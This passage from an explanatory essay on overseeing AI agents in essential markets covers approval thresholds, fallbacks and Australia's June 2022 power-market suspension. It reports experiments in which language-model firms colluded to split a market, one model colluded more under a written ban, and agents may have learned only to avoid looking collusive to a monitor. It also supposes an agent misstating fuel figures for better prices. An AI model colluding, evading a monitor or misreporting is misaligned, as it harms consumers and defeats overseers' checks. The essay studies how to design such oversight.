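Breeden doubts that a person can realistically approve everything an agent does, and simple arithmetic supports her. If an agent places 2,000 orders a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes 100 hours, or a working day for about 13 people. If only the most unusual 2% need approval, one person can check them in two hours.

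The threshold for requiring approval has to fit the harm. A limit in euros would catch an order for an expensive scanner but might miss one for a region's entire supply of a cheap drug. For essentials, a limit based on the hospital's normal use would be better, such as two weeks' supply per order. Approval stops individual large mistakes, but it doesn't stop a series of small orders that add up to one.

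Requiring human approval can cause harm through delay, which is a serious objection in a hospital. If an agent detects at two in the morning that fluids are running low and nobody can approve its order until eight, the order waits six hours and may miss the morning lorry. The answer is to decide in advance that normal supply continues if nobody responds. The hospital's agent might place the usual order immediately and hold only the excess for approval. A supplier's agent would have to keep delivering to a pharmacy until a person agreed to stop.

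### Making collusion unprofitable

Market rules can also remove the reward for collusion. *Institutional AI* tested this with language models that ran two firms selling the same two products. In each round, the firms decided how much of each product to make, and the price fell as total output rose. They could not send each other messages, but they could divide the market by each concentrating on a different product.

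The experiment ran GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in pairs, some of the same model and some of different models, under three conditions. In the first, no rule restricted the firms. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a simple program with fixed thresholds checked the market figures for signs that the firms were dividing the market. It first issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally excluded a firm for several rounds. Firms could get out of a fine by competing again.

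| Condition, 90 runs each | Severe collusion | Average score, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% of runs | 3.10 | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 | 76,711 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini actually colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced collusion for every combination of models. The idea behind them is that collusion stops paying when

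chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding.

If collusion brings in an extra 50 euros and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least 200 euros.

The threat alone usually did not deter the firms. The program issued 427 fines and had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, and it usually first acted around the fifth round. In a daily power auction, the fifth round would come within a week, which is very fast for a competition authority but too slow for a shortage that lasts one evening.

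The experiment scored collusion by the same two signs the monitoring program looked for, specialisation and concentration, so the firms may have learned in part just to avoid looking collusive. Profits fell by 16%, which suggests a real change, but the fines account for some of that fall. The agents also received regular notices about their status and how to improve it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the advice.

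Garra's pricing experiment helps with this last point, because nobody told the agents about the penalty. With the instructions that stressed profitability, all seven runs ended above the competitive price when there was no intervention. A warning about monitoring reduced this to six, and the hidden penalty to three. The program calculated

profit shown to the agent = actual profit − chance of detection × accumulated overcharge.

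A search of the agents' notes found no clear sign that they had noticed the penalty. They just saw that high prices earned less. Near the end, the penalty took only about 5% of their profits, so it doesn't have to be large once prices have come down.

Both experiments support the view that agents respond more reliably to incentives than to instructions. But the program in Garra's market had the exact competitive price. A real regulator would have to estimate it, and could fine an honest seller if the estimate were wrong. Estimating the price is easier for electricity than for a new drug, because grid operators such as PJM already estimate what each plant costs to run.

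The harshest penalty in *Institutional AI*, which forced the excluded firm's output to zero, would be dangerous in an essential market. If that firm ran a pivotal power plant, the penalty would cause the shortage the rule was supposed to prevent.

### When the market cannot close

A share market can close for an hour because nobody uses up shares. When it reopens, everyone owns what they owned before, and the main loss is the chance to trade in between. American exchanges stayed closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Electricity supply, however, has to match demand every second. If a home has no power from six until seven in the evening, using more at eight doesn't make up for the hour without heating. A hospital is between these two cases because it can use its stock of supplies for a few days.

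In an essential market, stopping an agent is therefore safe only if something else takes over its work. A *price cap* avoids this problem at first, because it leaves the market open. It immediately limits what a pivotal supplier can charge, whether a person or an agent makes the offer. The usual harm comes slowly, because a low cap discourages companies from building new plants. But in Australia in June 2022, a cap also reduced supply within hours.

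Australia's eastern and southern states share a power market with an emergency price cap, which applies after a week of very high prices. That June, the cap was 300 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour. It was winter, coal and gas were expensive, many plants were out of service, and there was little wind or sun. Gas had its own emergency cap of 40 dollars per gigajoule. At that price, a plant that burns ten gigajoules to produce a megawatt-hour would have paid 400 dollars for fuel and received 300 for the power.

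AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022), the grid operator's own account, describes what followed. Plant owners began to offer less power on 10 June, as prices approached the level that would trigger the cap. The cap took effect in Queensland on 12 June and in three other states a day later, and owners offered less again. In AEMO's announcement of the suspension, its chief executive called their decision understandable. Without intervention, supply was forecast to fall short at some hours by up to about a third of peak winter demand.

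AEMO ordered plants to make themselves available. By 14 June, its orders covered almost 5,000 MW, and the market's software could not satisfy all the conditions they created. At times, staff had to resolve up to half of the five-minute trading periods by hand, according to AEMO's *Market Suspension FAQs* (2022). On the afternoon of 15 June, AEMO suspended the market in every region.

The suspension stopped the auction from setting prices, but the power stations kept running. AEMO replaced the auction's prices with a published schedule based on prices from four weeks earlier, capped at 300 dollars. It planned a day ahead which plants it would need and ordered them to be ready. The usual software still sent the plants most of their instructions. AEMO also postponed maintenance on power lines, paid for emergency reserves on three occasions and asked people in New South Wales to use less electricity.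 Over the two weeks, it sent plant owners 483 notices about its orders.

Nobody lost power involuntarily, but it was close. On 13 June, the line between Queensland and New South Wales carried more than its safe limit for about an hour. When AEMO let the market set prices again on 23 June, a software error published prices of zero for the services that keep the grid's frequency stable. AEMO worried that plants would stop offering those services, and corrected the prices that morning. It watched the market for a day and then lifted the suspension.

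AEMO's *NEM suspension costs lower than expected* reports that generators claimed about 114 million dollars in compensation for the orders and the suspension, and that the emergency reserves cost another 80 million. The AEMC, which makes the market's rules, later awarded 35.7 million for losses under the cap. Electricity retailers pay most of the compensation for the orders and the suspension.

These events, which no AI agent caused, show what a fallback needs. AEMO had the legal power to give orders, and there were plants that could run, with staff who could carry out the orders. AEMO also relied on owners to report honestly and promptly how much power and fuel they had. If agents made those reports, an agent that misstated its plant's fuel to get a better price could undermine the fallback as well as the market. AEMO recommended that companies keep the figures accurate and train their operators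 for a suspension.

Payments need a fallback too, because people still have to buy food when a bank's systems are down. When discussing cyberattacks, Breeden asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in a programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. The same arrangement would help if a bank had to switch off a faulty payment agent.

A hospital can safely switch off its purchasing agent if

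days of stock > days until staff take over ordering + days for delivery.

If staff need two days to take over and deliveries take three, the hospital needs more than five days of stock. With only three, it would run out two days before the first new delivery. It can shorten the gap with a standing order, in which the supplier keeps sending last month's normal quantity if the agent stops ordering, much as AEMO fell back on prices from four weeks earlier. Staff also have to practise taking over. If the pharmacists have not ordered by hand for two years and the suppliers' phone numbers are stored in the agent's files, they will probably need more than two days.
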